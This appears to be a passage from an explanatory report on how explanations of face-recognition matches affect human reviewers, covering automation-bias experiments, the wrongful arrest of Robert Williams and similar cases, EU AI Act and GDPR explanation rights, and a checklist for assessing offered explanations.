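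A system can also make people think before they accept its advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues asked some participants to decide before they saw the AI's answer, made others wait for it, and let others choose whether to open the explanation. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw an answer and an explanation immediately. But when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A supplier that chooses the display users say they prefer may therefore make errors harder to catch.

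A passport operator can check a claim such as "both pictures show a mole below the left eye" by looking for the mole. A heat map highlighting the eyes doesn't help her check the match in this way, because it can look the same when the match is false.

### People who review face matches

Many organisations leave the final decision on a face match to a person, who is often less accurate than the system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces. Participants first judged each pair alone, then saw a simulated system's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

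Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's verdicts. They would have got 72 pairs right by accepting every verdict, but on average they got about 62, because they rejected some correct verdicts and accepted some wrong ones. On the six pairs where the system was wrong, the share of right answers fell by roughly a third to almost a half after people saw the verdict, depending on how long they had seen the faces. People who had been guessing were the most likely to switch to the wrong answer.

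These results may not fully apply at a passport desk. The participants were not professionals, and the faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, so nobody could look again after seeing the system's verdict. But *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports the same shortfall in five earlier experiments. People who trusted the system more gained more from it, as one would expect when it is right over 90% of the time.

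Routine use of face recognition software does not reliably make people better at checking its results. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of similar faces that an algorithm had selected from a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. A group of specialist facial examiners outperformed both by about 20 percentage points.

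The form of the output also affects people's judgement. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a more realistic mix of face pairs, only 10% of which showed different people. One group saw the system's similarity score, and another saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The system judged every pair correctly, but nobody in either group did.

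*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) found that "same" or "different" labels changed how certain people were without changing how well they could tell faces apart. The effect was equally strong whether people thought the label came from a computer or a person, even though they reported trusting computers more. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) found that people followed the algorithm's decision more when masks hid part of the faces. Reviewers therefore rely on the system most when the image is poor, which is also when the system is most likely to be wrong.

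A police search adds another difficulty, because the right person may not be among the candidates. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's picture from a surveillance camera with three candidates. All three were lookalikes whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

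Participants rated the similarity of the candidate with a score of 98 at an average of 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.20 for the candidate with a score of 84. The scores did not affect whom they picked, but 110 of the 149 picked somebody, although "none of them" was an option. In a second task, the researchers randomly assigned personal details to the candidates, and participants most often picked the one who supposedly had a record of similar crimes. This suggests that information about a candidate's past can influence what looks like a comparison of faces. Trained investigators might do better, since the participants were members of the public and most did badly on an attention check.

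### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The police had a dim surveillance picture of him in a baseball cap. They wrongly arrested Robert Williams, and the case is well documented because he sued the city with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

1. **The search.** An examiner at the Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs with a still from the video. The system returned a ranked list of candidates. According to the ACLU, an old driving licence photograph of Williams was only the ninth.
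2. **The lead.** The examiner chose Williams from the list and sent Detroit police a report with his photograph. A warning in capital letters explained that the report was an investigative lead, was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.
3. **The witness.** A detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six pictures and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had not been there during the theft and knew the thief only from the same surveillance video. She picked Williams.
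4. **The arrest.** The police used her choice to obtain a warrant. In January 2020, they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When they showed him the picture of the thief, he held it next to his face to show that it was someone else.

The output was readable, and its warning was correct. The police first gave it too much weight at the third step, when they treated a possible likeness as enough reason to put Williams in a line-up. They then treated the witness's choice as independent confirmation, even though the witness was judging resemblance to the same picture that the search had used to select Williams.

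Invented figures show how little such a choice is worth. Suppose the police give a candidate a 10% chance of being the thief. If a witness would pick the real thief 70% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, her choice raises that chance only to about 11%:

0.10 × 0.70 ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.11

If the innocent man looked no more like the thief than the other five people in the line-up, she would pick him about one time in six, and the same calculation would give 32%.

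Detroit settled the case in June 2024 for a reported $300,000 and agreed to rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before putting someone identified by a search in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. The settlement limits what officers may conclude from a result without changing the algorithm or its display.

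Other police forces have repeated the mistake. In a January 2025 investigation, The Washington Post found that 15 American police departments had arrested people after face searches without independent evidence against them. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, after they ran a face search on a grainy video and the victim picked him from a line-up. She had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter, and Williams's phone records placed him miles away. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota after a face search led a detective to her. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

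Since October 2024, Maryland has required police to have independently obtained evidence before they can use a face search to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Height, phone records and bank records are useful because they do not depend on how similar two faces look. Checking them would have helped these suspects more than a more detailed explanation of why the algorithm selected their faces.

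### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives different people a right to different kinds of information. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that search a database to identify people without their active involvement. The police search for the watch thief would count as high-risk, but the passport check would not, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be.

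Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. For identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

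**Article 86** lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can do this if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as face searches, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

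The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough. If the company that made the assessment claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

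Present methods can satisfy some of these requirements better than others:

| Who needs the information | What developers and users can supply now | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation using the system (Article 13) | Error rates at a stated threshold, measured for different groups and picture qualities | Reasons for an individual score |
| The person overseeing it (Article 14) | Training, warnings and the power to override | A display that reliably helps people notice errors |
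| The person affected (Article 86) | A record of the search, the candidate's rank, who reviewed it and what other evidence they had | Which facial properties produced the score |
| The person whose data a program used (C-203/22) | For credit, the effect of a different income or debt | For faces, a change that is meaningful to the person |

Article 86 requires less than it may seem to, because an organisation can describe the system's role in a decision without interpreting any of its activations. Robert Williams could have learned most of what he needed from a record of the four steps.

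The Court's wording, "actually applied", sets a higher standard because it excludes merely plausible accounts. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, similarly argue that forensic and legal uses need explanations that come from the decision process itself. They warn that users may be unable to tell these from post-hoc explanations, the kind most face matches come with. Doh, in *Faces in the Machine*, tries to make post-hoc explanations easier to read by altering meaningful parts of a face, measuring the effect on the match and having a language model describe the result. This shows how the system responded to the alterations, but does not by itself reveal the steps that produced the original score.

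The Court's suggestion of describing what would have changed the result also works better for credit than for faces. A customer can check or act on "With 200 euros less debt, you would have passed", but a woman wrongly matched in a face search can do neither with "With a narrower nose, you would not have matched". It would be more useful to know whether a sharper picture of the thief would have removed her from the list, but nobody can calculate this without such a picture. Haag found that explanations of this type did not measurably improve people's decisions, though those studies tested whether users made better choices, not whether the people affected could challenge a decision.

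The experiments most directly challenge the requirement for human oversight. Two reviewers who both see "match" before they look at the faces may make the same mistake, so a second review can add little. Hua and colleagues cite research in which people and algorithms judged faces independently, and combining their answers with a formula was more accurate than either alone. An organisation that wants two separate opinions therefore has to hide the system's answer until the reviewers have recorded theirs.

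### Can performance replace understanding?

If explanations add so little, an organisation might rely on a system that performs well in tests. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and evidence that it helped patients justified its use. By the same reasoning, a face system with a low measured error rate deserves more trust than a less accurate one with a persuasive explanation. The experiments with human reviewers support this argument, since people who rejected the system's verdicts made the results worse on average.

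Testing can also quantify the remaining risk. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without an error, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

This limit holds only for cases like those in the test. Suppose the test contained only good portraits, but 2% of a police force's searches use pictures from street cameras, and the system gives a wrong first candidate for half of those. The test may show no errors, although the system fails in 1% of all searches. Deliberate attacks are even harder to sample. Matschak and colleagues' car-price model was right about 98% of 1,000 test cases, but they could still produce obvious errors by manipulating its inputs.

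A rule can do well on a test and still be dangerous. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The rule was accurate for the recorded patients, but using it to send asthma patients home would have endangered them. The researchers decided not to use the network because they couldn't check what else it had learned.

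This is the strongest argument for understanding a system, but it supports using explanations to find general faults before anyone relies on the network. Experts did this with the help of the readable model. An operator with a few seconds and a heat map would find it much harder. Measured performance is therefore the better basis for accepting an ordinary match under tested conditions, while studying the network's internals is most useful for deciding which conditions still need testing.

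### A checklist for an offered explanation

An operator, a lawyer or the person affected can ask these questions about any explanation of a match:

1. **What is it about?** An explanation may state the answer, give reasons for it or describe an internal state. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.
2. **Where does it come from?** Find out whether it comes from the calculation that produced the decision or from another program that analysed the decision afterwards. In the second case, ask how the supplier tested it against the network.
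3. **Can someone check it?** Compare any named mark, distance or event with the photographs and records. Give no weight to a claim that nobody can check.
4. **Would a wrong match produce a different explanation?** Ask to see explanations for known false matches. If they look the same, the explanation can't help to catch one.
5. **How often is the system wrong on pictures like this one?** The error rate should come from similar lighting, resolution, age gaps and groups of people, and from the same kind of comparison or search.
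6. **What links this person to the event apart from the likeness?** A second person's opinion of the same picture doesn't count.
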